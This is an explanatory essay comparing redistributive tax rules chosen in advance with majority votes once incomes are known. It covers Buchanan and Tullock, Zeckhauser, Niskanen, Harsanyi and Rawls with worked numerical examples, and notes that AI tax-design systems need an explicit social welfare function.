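# Choosing redistributive rules in advance or by majority vote once incomes are known, and what this means for an AI tax designer

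## What is the difference between choosing a tax rule and voting on a tax?

A society can decide how much income to redistribute by agreeing on a lasting rule before people know what they will earn under it, or by taking a majority vote on taxes once everyone knows their own income. The same people may well choose differently in the two cases. This distinction is the foundation of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), in which the American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked which rules for collective decisions a self-interested person would accept in advance.

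In the chapter *Pareto Optimality, External Costs, and Income Redistribution*, the two economists borrow an example from bargaining theory. Two hunters are about to set out, and neither can tell who will bring home more. The economists suggest that each may expect to do best by agreeing, before they leave, on a rule for sharing the day's catch. If they wait until evening, the hunter with the larger catch will probably credit his own exceptional skill and be very reluctant to give up a share he might have promised that morning. Suppose one hunter brings back eight birds and the other brings back two. An equal split now takes three birds from the first hunter. In the morning, when each was equally likely to be the lucky one, agreeing to split equally would have been good for both, provided each thought that dropping from five birds to two would hurt more than rising from five to eight would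 please.

By evening the hunters know who gains from an equal split, and the lucky one has formed a view about what he deserves. Buchanan and Tullock's general theory of constitutions deals mostly with the first change.

### The two levels

Buchanan and Tullock define a constitution as a set of rules "agreed upon in advance and within which subsequent action will be conducted." This definition doesn't require a written document protected by a court. They describe a preface as the constitution of a jointly written book, and they use their own to record who contributed which chapters before either can take credit for the other's work or blame the other for his own errors.

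The constitutional level is the stage at which people choose lasting rules for later decisions. In an in-period vote, voters who know their incomes decide taxes by majority under the existing rules. Buchanan (2008), in *Constitutional Political Economy*, applies the same distinction to economics as a whole. Ordinary economics studies the choices people make within constraints imposed on them from outside, while constitutional economics studies how people choose the constraints. An introduction to the field on Econlib, an online economics library, describes constitutional rules as rules about how to make ordinary policies. People should be slower to change them because they structure all later bargaining, but they are still human rules that people can criticise and replace.

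People may agree more easily on rules than on the decisions that come later. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the chapter that sets out their central model, Buchanan and Tullock compare the constitutional stage to players discussing the rules before a game. No player can tell which rule will help them in a particular round, so each has a selfish reason to want rules that make a good game for the average player. Any disagreement left is about how a rule would work in practice, and discussion can narrow it. Voters who expect to win some votes and lose others, but can't predict which, are in a similar position. They have little to gain from a rule that favours one class or region, since they may turn out not to belong to it.

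The model doesn't settle how people combine their individual choices of rules into one constitution. They need a rule for doing that, then a rule for choosing that rule, and so on. Buchanan and Tullock recognize this regress and set it aside by assuming that everyone must agree at this last stage. An in-period vote needs only a bare majority. The two levels therefore differ both in what people know and in how many of them must consent, and if a comparison changes both at once, we can't tell which one caused the difference in results.

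The model also applies only when people really are uncertain about which rules would benefit them. Its authors say it has little relevance to a society that sharp class, racial, religious or ethnic divisions split into predictable voting blocs, one of which already has the upper hand. Members of the dominant group then have a good idea which rules would suit them. The problem is smaller when people can move between groups, because coalitions then tend not to last. In any large society, the unanimous agreement is also hypothetical. Econlib's introduction concedes that this is not the same as actual consent, and that asking what uncertain people could accept provides a standard for judging coercion but does not make it voluntary.

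Most of *The Calculus of Consent* concerns procedure, especially how large a share of the group must agree before it can act. The hunters, however, agree on the division itself, which is a matter of substance. Both kinds of rule belong to the constitutional level. A society might require a two-thirds vote for any change in income tax, set a tax rate in advance, or state the goal that all later tax laws must serve. These rules differ a good deal in how much they leave later voters to decide.

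### A tax simple enough to vote on

To compare the levels, economists usually strip the tax system down to a linear tax with an equal cash grant. Everyone pays the same percentage of every pound they earn, and the government hands the revenue back in equal amounts. Write $t$ for the tax rate, $y$ for a person's income and $\bar{y}$ for the average income in the society. If the government keeps nothing for other purposes, the grant is $t\bar{y}$, and the person ends up with

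$$(1-t)\,y + t\bar{y} \;=\; y + t(\bar{y} - y).$$

The right-hand side shows who gains. Anyone below the average income receives more than they pay, and anyone above it pays more than they receive. Here are five invented people, with an average income of £40,000 and a tax rate of 25%:

| Income before tax | Tax | Grant | Income afterwards | Average rate, net of the grant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
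| £10,000 | £2,500 | £10,000 | £17,500 | −75% |
| £20,000 | £5,000 | £10,000 | £25,000 | −25% |
| £30,000 | £7,500 | £10,000 | £32,500 | −8% |
| £40,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 | £40,000 | 0% |
| £100,000 | £25,000 | £10,000 | £85,000 | 15% |

The marginal rate is the tax on the next pound a person earns. It is 25% for all five people, and it affects whether an extra hour of work is worthwhile. The average rate is the whole tax bill, here after subtracting the grant, as a share of income. It rises from −75% to 15%, so the tax redistributes from richer to poorer even though everyone faces the same marginal rate. Real income taxes usually have several brackets with rising marginal rates. Theorists often use the linear tax because one number describes it completely and because a majority can't use it to single out a particular minority to pay. The table treats incomes as given, which is an important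 simplification because people may earn less when they keep less of what they earn.

In an in-period vote, each of the five people knows which row is theirs. Three gain from the tax, one comes out level and one loses £15,000, so if they vote in their own interest, the tax beats no tax. At the constitutional level, people can see the table, or something like it, but not which row will be theirs. (In Buchanan and Tullock's version they know less, because they also cannot foresee all the issues that will come up.) The average of the second-to-last column is £40,000, the same as before tax, so someone who cared only about average income would have no reason to want the tax. Any reason to want it has to come from how people value the low and high incomes in that column.

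### What an extra pound is worth

Economists use "utility" to mean how well off a person is by their own judgement. Marginal utility is the utility added by one more pound. Economists usually assume it declines as income rises, so a pound matters more to someone living on £10,000 than it would to the same person on £100,000. In *Pareto Optimality, External Costs, and Income Redistribution*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that a person choosing rules at the constitutional level may see redistribution as a kind of income insurance. They assume that marginal utility declines, but nothing more about how utility varies with income.

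How fast does marginal utility fall? A common way to put a number on it is the formula

$$u(c) = \frac{c^{\,1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta},$$

where $c$ is income after tax and $\eta$ (eta) measures the bend of the curve. An extra pound then adds utility in proportion to $1/c^{\eta}$. At $\eta = 0$ every pound counts the same. At $\eta = 1$, where the formula turns into the logarithm of income, doubling someone's income halves the value of their next pound. The number is not settled. The UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting, which needs it in order to compare costs and benefits falling in different years, cites estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 and adopts 1.0. The range looks narrow. Yet it means that a pound is worth ten times as much at £10,000 as at £100,000 on the lowest figure, and about 32 times as much on the highest.

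The same curve describes attitudes to risk. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a person's income is £20,000 or £80,000. The average is £50,000, but with $\eta = 1$ this person would be equally happy with £40,000 for certain, and with $\eta = 1.5$ about £35,600. This willingness to accept a lower average income in return for a safer one is called risk aversion. Used this way, the curve compares one person's possible futures. Comparing what a pound is worth to different people is a further step, and Buchanan and Tullock say they do not need such comparisons in the usual sense.

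Anyone who wants to rank whole societies needs a social welfare function, or something close to it. This is a formula that combines the utilities of all members of a society into a single number, to rank any two outcomes. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), a paper on rules for groups of software agents, gives the two standard forms. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's utility, and a Rawlsian one, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the utility of the worst-off person. Choosing any specific form requires a value judgement, a point the paper repeats from the economists Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson, so data on incomes alone cannot settle the choice.

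Which tax ranks first can depend on the formula and on the value of $\eta$. Suppose a low tax leaves two people with £20,000 and £90,000, while a higher tax would leave them with £25,000 and £65,000. The total is smaller under the higher tax because people work less, and for simplicity this example leaves out the value of their extra free time. The Rawlsian formula ranks the higher tax first because the poorer person has more. The utilitarian sum ranks the lower tax first with $\eta = 1$ and the higher tax first with $\eta = 1.5$. At $\eta = 1.3$ the two are almost level. All three values of $\eta$ are in the British guidance.

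Much of the content of such a formula is in its welfare weights. A person's welfare weight is the value the chosen objective puts on giving them one more pound. Under the low tax, the utilitarian sum with $\eta = 1$ gives the poorer person a weight four and a half times the richer person's. The Rawlsian formula gives the richer person a weight of zero.

### Why an AI tax designer raises the question

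An AI tax designer is an AI system that searches for the tax schedule that scores best on a given objective. An early example is in *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), which simulates a small economy where four or ten artificial workers gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for income. At the start of each simulated year, a planning program sets the marginal tax rates, and the simulation shares out the revenue equally. The workers and the planner both use reinforcement learning, adjusting their behaviour by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. The workers' reward depends on their after-tax income and how much they have worked, while the planner's is the change in social welfare.

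Somebody has to write down a social welfare function before the planner can learn anything. Zheng and colleagues tried two, an average of the workers' utilities with extra weight for low earners and equality multiplied by productivity, and they note that the person using the system may choose any objective. The choice changed the ranking even of taxes that no AI had designed. A schedule from the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula always beat a stylised version of the US federal income tax on the first objective, but often lost to it on the second. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also warns that the welfare ranking depends on the function chosen, and on real people not behaving in ways that the simulation leaves out. Zheng and colleagues called their results a first step, not ready for use as real policy. Later systems such as *LLM Economist* (2025) and *TaxAgent*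 (2025) use a language model as the planner.

People can set taxes without a formula. Members of a parliament can pass a tax bill while disagreeing about its purpose, and officials can leave the final weighing to someone else. *The Green Book* (2026) is the UK government's guidance on assessing policy options, and officials can also apply its principles to taxes. It does not set the government's objectives. Under this guidance, no single summary figure is a sufficient basis for a decision, and ministers and other decision makers balance distribution, risk and cost at the end. A program of the kind that Zheng and colleagues built needs that balance expressed as a number it can compute before it starts designing a tax.

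A democracy that wanted to use such a system would therefore have to state quite precisely how much a pound to one citizen counts against a pound to another. It could do so in a lasting rule or let each new majority rewrite the formula, and three questions bear on that choice. What would people choose when setting a lasting rule, and what would they choose when voting as each new majority forms? Is the difference real in practice, or do people setting a lasting rule usually know enough about their prospects to vote their interests anyway? If the difference is real, should a democracy fix the objective in a lasting rule or leave it to each majority?

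## Why would people who do not know their future income agree to redistribute?

In *Pareto Optimality, External Costs, and Income Redistribution*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that self-interested people might choose a lasting rule that redistributes income because a pound is worth more to a person in a bad year than in a good one. A transfer doesn't raise average income, so someone who can't tell whether they will pay or receive should expect no gain in pounds, and organising the votes takes time. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that if these were the only considerations, people at the constitutional level would never let the government redistribute, yet almost every society redistributes some income.

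### Insurance that no company can sell

If marginal utility declines, people can raise their total lifetime utility by giving up some income in good years and receiving more in bad ones. Insurance does this. In *Uncertainty and the Need for Collective Action* (1969), the economist Richard Zeckhauser imagines 100 people who each have a $10,000 house and $10,000 of other wealth. One house burns down every year. With logarithmic utility ($\eta = 1$), each person would pay up to $138 a year to avoid a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $10,000. Sharing the losses equally costs each of them only $100, so everyone is better off joining if they decide before they know whose house will burn.

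Buchanan and Tullock mention several obstacles to buying the same protection against a low income from an insurance company. A person's good and bad years may not balance out, since some people have a long run of one or the other. People starting out in life rarely have enough wealth to pay the premium, and a company would struggle to enforce a contract that takes money from its customers in all their best years. The most basic problem is that insured people can change their behaviour, which economists call moral hazard. Someone who receives a payment whenever their income is low has less reason to earn a high one.

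Zeckhauser adds that timing is a problem, because people old enough to sign a contract already know a good deal about their prospects. He suggests that Ivy League students and people who dropped out of school in a ghetto might have agreed to a massive redistribution before birth, when none of them knew which group they would join.

Buchanan and Tullock admit that a government scheme doesn't remove moral hazard either, but they think people may accept the cost more willingly if everyone has to take part. The government can also make people contribute in their good years, so those who turn out to be lucky can't drop out. For these reasons, a person who cares only about their own welfare may want the rules to provide for redistribution.

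Zeckhauser's version of this argument relies on a guess about what people would have agreed to. He proposes that if all the players of a game would have agreed to a rule in advance, we should apply it even after the game has begun. For example, he thinks that coal-rich Appalachia might have joined a scheme in the 1920s to help whichever regions later became depressed, and that this could justify federal aid to depressed areas in the 1960s. Buchanan and Tullock instead have in mind living people who really don't know how a rule will affect them. Buchanan later called this condition a partial "veil of uncertainty" (quoted in Berggren 2012, *The Calculus of Consent at 50*). The veil comes from the rule itself, because people who expect a rule to last for a long time and govern many later decisions can't easily work out whether it will favour them. Zeckhauser's unborn parties are closer to those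 behind Rawls's veil of ignorance.

### What a majority could do with the power

Someone who wants income insurance also has to think about who will run it. Suppose the constitution allows a simple majority to make any transfers it likes. Members of the winning coalition receive the money and other people pay, so each member sees a benefit in every extra transfer and no cost. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that redistribution will then go "too far", meaning beyond what the same people would have chosen when they were setting the rules and did not know who would be in the majority.

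Suppose three people have an equal chance of ending up with £15,000, £30,000 or £45,000, and their utility is the square root of their income, which corresponds to $\eta = 0.5$. Without redistribution, each person's prospects are worth the same to them as a certain income of about £28,650. An equal split would give each of them £30,000, so they have a reason to want insurance. But suppose any two of them can vote to take everything from the third and share the total equally, and each is equally likely to be left out. Everyone then has a two in three chance of getting £45,000 and a one in three chance of getting nothing, which is worth only £20,000 for certain. They would rather have no redistribution than leave it to an unrestricted majority. A real majority would probably take less than everything, and the loss depends on how much it takes.

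The money might not even go to the poor. In the previous section's table of five people, the three with £30,000, £40,000 and £100,000 are a majority, and without further rules they could vote to take money from the other two. A linear tax with an equal grant would prevent this, but Buchanan and Tullock assume no such restriction. They think someone choosing a constitution might reject direct redistribution by vote altogether and try to write the insurance plan into the constitution.

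They also believe that existing constitutions reflect this fear. Governments usually can't single out particular people for arbitrary transfers and must define general categories. In 1962, according to Buchanan and Tullock, Western societies also rarely let ordinary votes decide directly on redistribution, though they redistributed a great deal indirectly by paying for public services with progressive taxes. This is fairly weak evidence about motives. A ban on arbitrary transfers also protects people from corruption and persecution, so those who adopted it need not have feared excessive redistribution. The model also can't settle the empirical question of whether real majorities take more than people would have chosen in advance.

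### How many people should have to agree?

A constitution can protect people by requiring more than a bare majority. Buchanan and Tullock's *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* explains how a person would choose how many people must agree. External costs are the losses a person expects from decisions that other people make against their interests. These fall as more people have to agree, and they reach zero under unanimity because everyone has a veto. Decision-making costs are the time and effort spent reaching agreement. These rise as more people have to agree, and they become very large near unanimity because anyone can hold out for a better deal. The person chooses the rule with the lowest sum of the two costs.

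Buchanan and Tullock draw these costs as curves and don't give a formula, but a simple one shows how the choice works. Let $s$ be the share of the group that a decision can overrule, so that $s = 0$ means unanimity. Suppose the total cost to one person is

$$T(s) = as + \frac{b}{s},$$

where $a$ measures how badly an unwelcome decision could hurt them and $b$ measures how hard it is to reach agreement. The total is lowest at $s = \sqrt{b/a}$. If $a = 40$ and $b = 10$, the best rule lets half the group overrule the other half, and the total cost is 40. If $a$ rises to 90, the best rule is a two-thirds majority and the total cost is 60.

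The 50% plus one result depends on the first pair of numbers, which I chose to produce it. Other numbers would produce 40% or 80%.

Buchanan and Tullock also argue that, unless one of their curves bends sharply at the halfway mark, requiring 51% agreement is not much better than requiring 49%. They expect people to choose different rules for different kinds of decision, and to require near-unanimity for decisions that could take away property or other established rights. Their example is a zoning board that needs the consent of nearly all the neighbours before it changes how an owner may use a piece of land.

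Redistribution raises external costs because bargaining can't remove them. Suppose a majority wants a road that is worth less than it costs. The people who would pay for it would lose more than the majority would gain, so they can offer the majority enough to drop the plan. With a pure transfer of £1,000, the loser would offer at most £1,000 to stop it, which is no more than the majority would get from the transfer.

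People also compare the total cost with the cost of leaving the matter to private arrangements. In the example above, if that cost were 50, they would let the group decide on the first activity, at a cost of 40, but not on redistribution under any voting rule. Requiring a larger majority also weakens the insurance plan, since under a two-thirds rule a little over a third of voters can block payments to the poor. The alternative is to limit what voters can decide. Buchanan and Tullock note that when laws must apply generally, without discriminating between people, external costs fall and people can accept a smaller majority. A constitution that allowed only linear taxes with equal grants might therefore let a bare majority set the rate.

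### What the insurance is worth

William Niskanen, an economist who chaired the libertarian Cato Institute, illustrated the insurance argument with numerical examples in *A Constitutional Approach to Taxes and Transfers* (1986). He assumes that people know their own preferences and the range of possible incomes, but not what their own income will be. In his first example, income is "manna", meaning that it doesn't depend on effort. A person has an even chance of receiving $12,000 or $48,000 a year, and their utility is the square root of their income. The average is $30,000, but the person would be equally satisfied with a guaranteed $27,000. They would therefore give up as much as $3,000 a year for a scheme that removed the risk.

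For any two equally likely incomes $y_L$ and $y_H$, the most this person would pay is

$$\left(\frac{\sqrt{y_H}-\sqrt{y_L}}{2}\right)^2.$$

Niskanen works out three cases with the same average:

| Two equally likely incomes | Certain income of equal worth | Most a person would pay for the scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20,000 or $40,000 | $29,142 | $858 |
| $12,000 or $48,000 | $27,000 | $3,000 |
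| $6,667 or $53,333 | $24,428 | $5,572 |

The income gap in the second row is 1.8 times the gap in the first, but the person would pay 3.5 times as much. Niskanen suggests that the first row could describe someone choosing social insurance for their own generation, and the last row could describe the same person choosing it for distant grandchildren. On this view, a law and a constitutional rule differ only in how much uncertainty people face when they choose them.

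The calculation gives a range of acceptable schemes. At one end of the range in the second row, a tax of $18,000 on high earners could pay for a transfer of $18,000 to low earners, leaving everyone with $30,000. At the other end, a tax of $21,000 and a transfer of $15,000 would leave everyone with $27,000 and the state with $3,000 per person. The state could spend this money on courts and police, or waste it, and Niskanen doesn't think people can fully settle how it will be used at the constitutional stage.

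These amounts depend heavily on the choice of the square root. At $\eta = 1$, the value in the British guidance, the gamble in the second row is worth $24,000, and the person would pay $6,000 to avoid it. At $\eta = 1.5$, they would pay about $8,700.

### When people choose how much to work

Niskanen's second example brings in moral hazard. He takes it from a 1974 paper by Zeckhauser, rescaling the numbers and correcting an error, and Zeckhauser had already published a version in 1969. Each person has an equal chance of four hourly wages and divides 100 hours a week between work and leisure. Their utility is the square root of income multiplied by the square root of leisure. Zeckhauser looked for the tax that would give people the highest expected utility before they knew their wage, with total taxes equal to total transfers. Niskanen's version comes out as follows:

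| Hourly wage | Weekly hours | Earnings in a year | Net transfer, or tax (−) | Income afterwards | Average rate, net of the transfer | Marginal rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $6 | 27.8 | $8,347 | $6,095 | $14,442 | −73.0% | 33.3% |
| $12 | 41.5 | $24,900 | $1,222 | $26,122 | −4.9% | 25.6% |
| $18 | 46.7 | $42,016 | −$2,473 | $39,543 | 5.9% | 17.6% |
| $24 | 49.7 | $59,584 | −$4,844 | $54,740 | 8.1% | 9.4% |

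The marginal rate falls as earnings rise, which is the opposite of most real income taxes. Someone who earns $24 an hour produces four times as much per hour as someone who earns $6, so more output is lost if the tax discourages the high earner from working. A high rate on the first few thousand dollars still raises money from high earners, because they earn those dollars too, but it doesn't affect whether they work an extra hour. The redistribution comes from an equal grant, which is about $9,000 a year in Niskanen's dollars under Zeckhauser's formula. As a result, the average rate rises with income even though the marginal rate falls.

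Total transfers are only 5.4% of earnings, which a comparison with no tax helps to explain. Without a tax, everyone would work 50 hours a week under this utility formula, and a person on $6 an hour would earn $15,000. The scheme leaves that person with slightly less money but 22 more hours of leisure, and average earnings fall by about 10%. Niskanen's figures imply that, for someone who doesn't yet know their wage, the whole scheme is worth about as much as a 1.75% rise in every wage. With the risk aversion implied by $\eta = 1$, the same scheme would be worth about as much as a 5% rise, and one designed for that level of risk aversion would be worth more.

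Niskanen compares the 5.4% with US government transfers, which he puts at about 13.5% of net national product. He argues that a share that large would be right only if wages varied much more than in his example. But greater aversion to risk would also justify larger transfers, and he doesn't vary that assumption. Zeckhauser reports that using other utility functions and distributions of earning power did not markedly change his results, but he omits the details.

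### Would everyone agree?

In these examples everyone has the same preferences and the same prospects, so if one person accepts a scheme, they all do. Real people differ in how much they dislike risk. Someone with $\eta = 0$, who cares only about average income, would pay nothing to avoid Niskanen's gamble between $12,000 and $48,000. If the scheme cost $2,000 per person to run, they would vote against it, while someone with square-root utility would vote for it. Buchanan and Tullock concede in a footnote to *The Rule of Unanimity*, the next chapter of their book, that sharp differences in utility functions could prevent unanimous agreement.

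It matters even more if people already know something about their prospects. Suppose the same two incomes are possible, the average in the society is still $30,000, and taxes have no effect on earnings. Everyone votes on the rate of a linear tax with an equal grant, but some people have reason to think that they are more likely than others to get the high income. The rates they would choose are:

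| Person's chance of getting $48,000 | Preferred tax rate, square-root utility | Preferred tax rate, $\eta = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 55% | 67% | 83% |
| 60% | 36% | 67% |
| 67% | 0% | 44% |
| 80% | 0% | 0% |

With square-root utility, someone whose chance of a high income rises from 50% to 60% cuts their preferred tax rate by almost two-thirds. Good grades or rich parents could easily raise a person's estimated chance by that much. But as long as nobody's chance reaches two in three, everyone prefers some small tax to none, so they can all agree to redistribute even if they disagree about how much. Under unanimity, the person with the best prospects has the most power, because they can veto any tax that leaves them worse off than no tax.

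People may also disagree about what a rule would do. Berggren notes that Buchanan and the economist Viktor Vanberg later distinguished the outcomes people want from their theories about which rules will produce them. The veil of uncertainty can make people's interests more alike, but they may still disagree about how much less a surgeon would work if taxes went up, and they may still have different attitudes to risk. In the laboratory experiment in *When More Uncertainty Leads to Insufficient Redistribution*, participants made both redistributive and libertarian choices even when they had no information about their own position.

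One way to get the remaining people to agree is to pay them. *Justifications for Redistribution* (2018) discusses Buchanan's 1975 suggestion that a unanimous social contract may require side payments. If the poor would otherwise reject the rules, a transfer could secure their consent. This reason for redistribution doesn't depend on insurance. *Anarchy, Efficiency, and Redistribution* (2000) develops another, based on reciprocity in trade, that doesn't require risk aversion. But people with good prospects can also demand payment for joining, and paying them would undo part of the insurance.

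### From a small scheme to none

Niskanen ends by suggesting that people at the constitutional level might give the government no authority to redistribute income at all. His second example leaves out several costs. Taxes may lead people to choose more pleasant jobs over better-paid ones and to invest less in their skills. Taxes on investment income reduce the stock of capital. The state needs money for other purposes, it wastes some of what it collects, and private groups spend resources competing for the rest. Each of these costs lowers the amount of redistribution people would want. If the scheme is worth only 1.75% of wages before they are counted, they don't have to be very large to cancel the benefit.

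That figure, however, depends on the square root and on a range of wages in which even the least productive person can earn $6 an hour, so nobody in the example is too ill or disabled to work. Buchanan and Tullock's chooser wants insurance against "dire poverty", and that insurance would be worth much more if the chooser risked having no earnings at all.

The weaker incentive to work doesn't by itself bring the best tax down to zero. Starting from no tax, a very small one hardly changes how much people work, and the resulting loss grows roughly with the square of the rate. The gain from moving money to people who need it more grows in proportion to the rate, so it exceeds the loss when the rate is low. To reject even a small scheme, people would need to expect some other problem, such as a high fixed cost of running it, heavy waste, or large existing taxes that already discourage work. They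 might also expect later majorities to expand any scheme the constitution permits. Buchanan and Tullock worry about this kind of over-redistribution, and Niskanen seems to as well, since he complains that the United States has no effective constitutional limits on transfers.

Niskanen's other premise is a right to leave. If people can emigrate, or secede together with others, the state can't take more from them than they would lose by leaving. He expects people choosing a constitution to protect this right because it is consistent with "maximum compatible liberty". That value doesn't follow from the wish for insurance. Someone who wanted only insurance would have a reason to restrict the right to leave, because the high earners whose taxes pay for the scheme have the most to gain from leaving.

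## What do Harsanyi and Rawls derive from not knowing who one will be?

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both ask what rules people would choose for a society if they didn't know which of its members they would be. Harsanyi argues that they would follow the expected-utility rule and choose the society with the highest average utility. Rawls argues that they would choose principles that include the difference principle, under which inequalities are just only if they most benefit the worst-off group. Both ask what is just, whereas Buchanan and Tullock asked what real people might accept.

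### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi separates preferences from moral judgements. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), his reply to Rawls, he describes a man who prefers capitalism because it makes him wealthy, while under socialism he would be a minor official at best. Nobody would call that a moral judgement, but on Harsanyi's account it becomes one if the man chooses as though he had the same probability of taking any person's place in each system, from the best-off to the worst-off. He probably knows his real position, so he has to make a serious effort to disregard it.

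Taking someone's place includes taking on their tastes. For example, someone judging whether a college should serve a lot of fish has to consider the students' taste for fish rather than their own. Harsanyi thinks we can compare people in this way because the same basic psychological laws govern everyone, so a person with someone else's biology and life history would presumably have that person's preferences too.

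Harsanyi then takes his theory of choice under risk from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In their theory, utility is a number that we work out from a person's choices between gambles. We can give the worst possible income a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. If someone is indifferent between £30,000 for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best income and a 30% chance of the worst, then £30,000 has a utility of 0.7 for them. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. As *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains, a person whose preferences satisfy four axioms ranks all gambles by their expected utility.

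If a society has $n$ members with utilities $u_1, \dots, u_n$, then a person with an equal chance of being each of them has an expected utility of

$$\frac{1}{n}u_1 + \frac{1}{n}u_2 + \dots + \frac{1}{n}u_n \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i .$$

The right-hand side is the society's average utility, so the person chooses the society where that average is highest. The algebra is trivial, and the conclusion rests entirely on the assumptions. Harsanyi sketched this argument in only a few lines in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953), according to *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (2018), a handbook chapter that calls it the impartial observer theorem.

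### The same formula without a veil

Harsanyi's second paper on the subject, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), adds a separate result, the aggregation theorem. Here nobody has to imagine being anyone else. The theorem has three premises:

1. Each member of society ranks risky prospects by expected utility.
2. Society as a whole, or whoever judges on its behalf, also ranks them by some expected utility.
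3. If every member is indifferent between two prospects, society is indifferent too.

Social welfare must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, $W = a_1u_1 + \dots + a_nu_n$, possibly plus a constant.

An example with two people shows why. In prospect A, a coin toss decides which of them gets a utility of 1, and the other gets 0. In prospect B, a coin toss decides whether both get 1 or both get 0. Each person has an even chance of getting 1 either way, so both are indifferent, and by the third premise society is too. Since society also uses expected utility, this means that

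$$\tfrac12 W(1,0) + \tfrac12 W(0,1) \;=\; \tfrac12 W(1,1) + \tfrac12 W(0,0).$$

Rearranging gives $W(1,1) - W(0,1) = W(1,0) - W(0,0)$, so raising the first person from 0 to 1 adds the same amount to social welfare whether the second person has 1 or 0. A formula that counts only the worst-off person breaks this rule. It gives B an expected score of one half and A a score of zero, although both people are indifferent between A and B.

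An egalitarian could reject the third premise. Each person in the example considers only their own prospects, but A always leaves one person well off and the other badly off, while B never does. Anyone who thinks such a gap is bad in itself has a reason to prefer B that neither person's prospects reflect.

The theorem also doesn't set the weights $a_i$. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, a forum post about the theorem, points out that some people could count for more than others, and that equal treatment requires another assumption. In the equal-chance argument, the weights are equal because one has the same probability of being each person. Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980), in *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism*, also list a third defence, which assumes that social welfare is separable with respect to individual utilities.

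### What Rawls's parties do not know

In Rawls's version, set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), people choose principles of justice from behind a veil of ignorance. He calls this situation the original position. The parties don't know their class, wealth, intelligence or strength, what they want from life, or how much they dislike risk. They also don't know how rich their society is or which generation they belong to. They do understand economics, politics and psychology in general terms, and they assume they will want more rather than less of whatever is useful for almost any plan of life, such as liberties, opportunities and income. They don't envy each other.

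Since nobody can tell which principles would favour them, they have nothing to bargain over. Rawls thinks they would start by dividing everything equally. They would then accept an inequality in income if it made everyone better off than under equal division, for example because higher pay encourages people to train for difficult jobs. The people who gain least in effect have a veto, which leads to the difference principle. Equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity take priority over it, so nobody can trade a basic liberty for a higher income.

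Rawls agrees that the parties would choose average utility if they had no aversion to risk and reasoned as though they had an equal chance of being anyone. But he denies that they have grounds for assuming equal chances. The assumption follows a rule of the mathematician Laplace, who would treat two urns as equally likely to be the one in front of us if we knew only that they contained different mixtures of red and black balls. Rawls finds this rule too weak a basis for an agreement that will govern the lives of the parties' descendants. He wants probabilities to rest on some knowledge of the society, and the veil removes all such knowledge. The parties can't even list the possible societies, let alone say how likely each one is.

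Harsanyi replies that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose someone offers you a free choice between $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses. Whichever you choose, you act as if that result has at least an even chance. Similarly, a person who plans only for the worst outcome acts as if it were certain or nearly so, which Harsanyi considers unjustified. He also says the equal-chance assumption can be read as the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight, in which case it needs no evidence about probabilities. This reading is close to Rawls's own view that these "as-if" probabilities are an indirect way of stipulating the utilitarian principle, but Rawls thinks the principle should have been a conclusion.

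### When to plan for the worst

The maximin rule ranks options by their worst outcomes and picks the one whose worst outcome is best. Rawls calls it an unusual rule and says that it is not a suitable guide to uncertain choices in general. He thinks it makes sense under three conditions:

- The chooser can't know the probabilities, or can estimate them only very insecurely.
- The chooser cares little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
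- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls argues that the original position meets all three conditions to a high degree. People behind the veil do not know the probabilities. His principles guarantee them liberties and a satisfactory standard of living, and he sees little reason to risk these for the chance of more. Some people have argued that a society that maximised utility might permit serfdom or other serious losses of liberty.

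The argument is much stronger for liberty than for income. A person might well refuse to risk slavery at any odds, but it is harder to believe that someone with a guaranteed £15,000 a year would care little about having £30,000. Rawls seems to have come to a similar view. In a preface dated 1990, he says that he would now separate the two arguments. He calls the case for preferring the difference principle to average utility, once liberties and opportunities are secure, "less evident" than the case for the liberties, and income tax depends on the less evident case.

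### Where the two rules disagree

Suppose a society has two groups of equal size, everyone has the same tastes, and basic liberties and fair opportunities are secure. Under a low tax, people in the poorer group each have £12,000 after tax and people in the richer group each have £60,000. Under a high tax, they have £15,000 and £30,000. The total is lower because people work much less. For simplicity, only income matters to them.

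The difference principle selects the high tax because the worse-off group has £15,000 under it and £12,000 under the low tax. Harsanyi's chooser has an even chance of being in either group, so the answer depends on $\eta$, the measure of risk aversion used earlier. At $\eta = 1$, the low tax is worth as much to this person as a guaranteed income of about £26,800, and the high tax only about £21,200. At $\eta = 2$, each tax is worth exactly £20,000. Above 2, Harsanyi's chooser also prefers the high tax.

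The poorer group gains £3,000 in this example. If it gained less, and the richer group still fell to £30,000, the chooser would have to be more averse to risk before switching:

| Poorer group's income under the high tax | Gain compared with the low tax | $\eta$ at which Harsanyi's chooser switches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £15,000 | £3,000 | 2.0 |
| £13,000 | £1,000 | 2.8 |
| £12,100 | £100 | 4.7 |
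| £12,001 | £1 | 9.0 |

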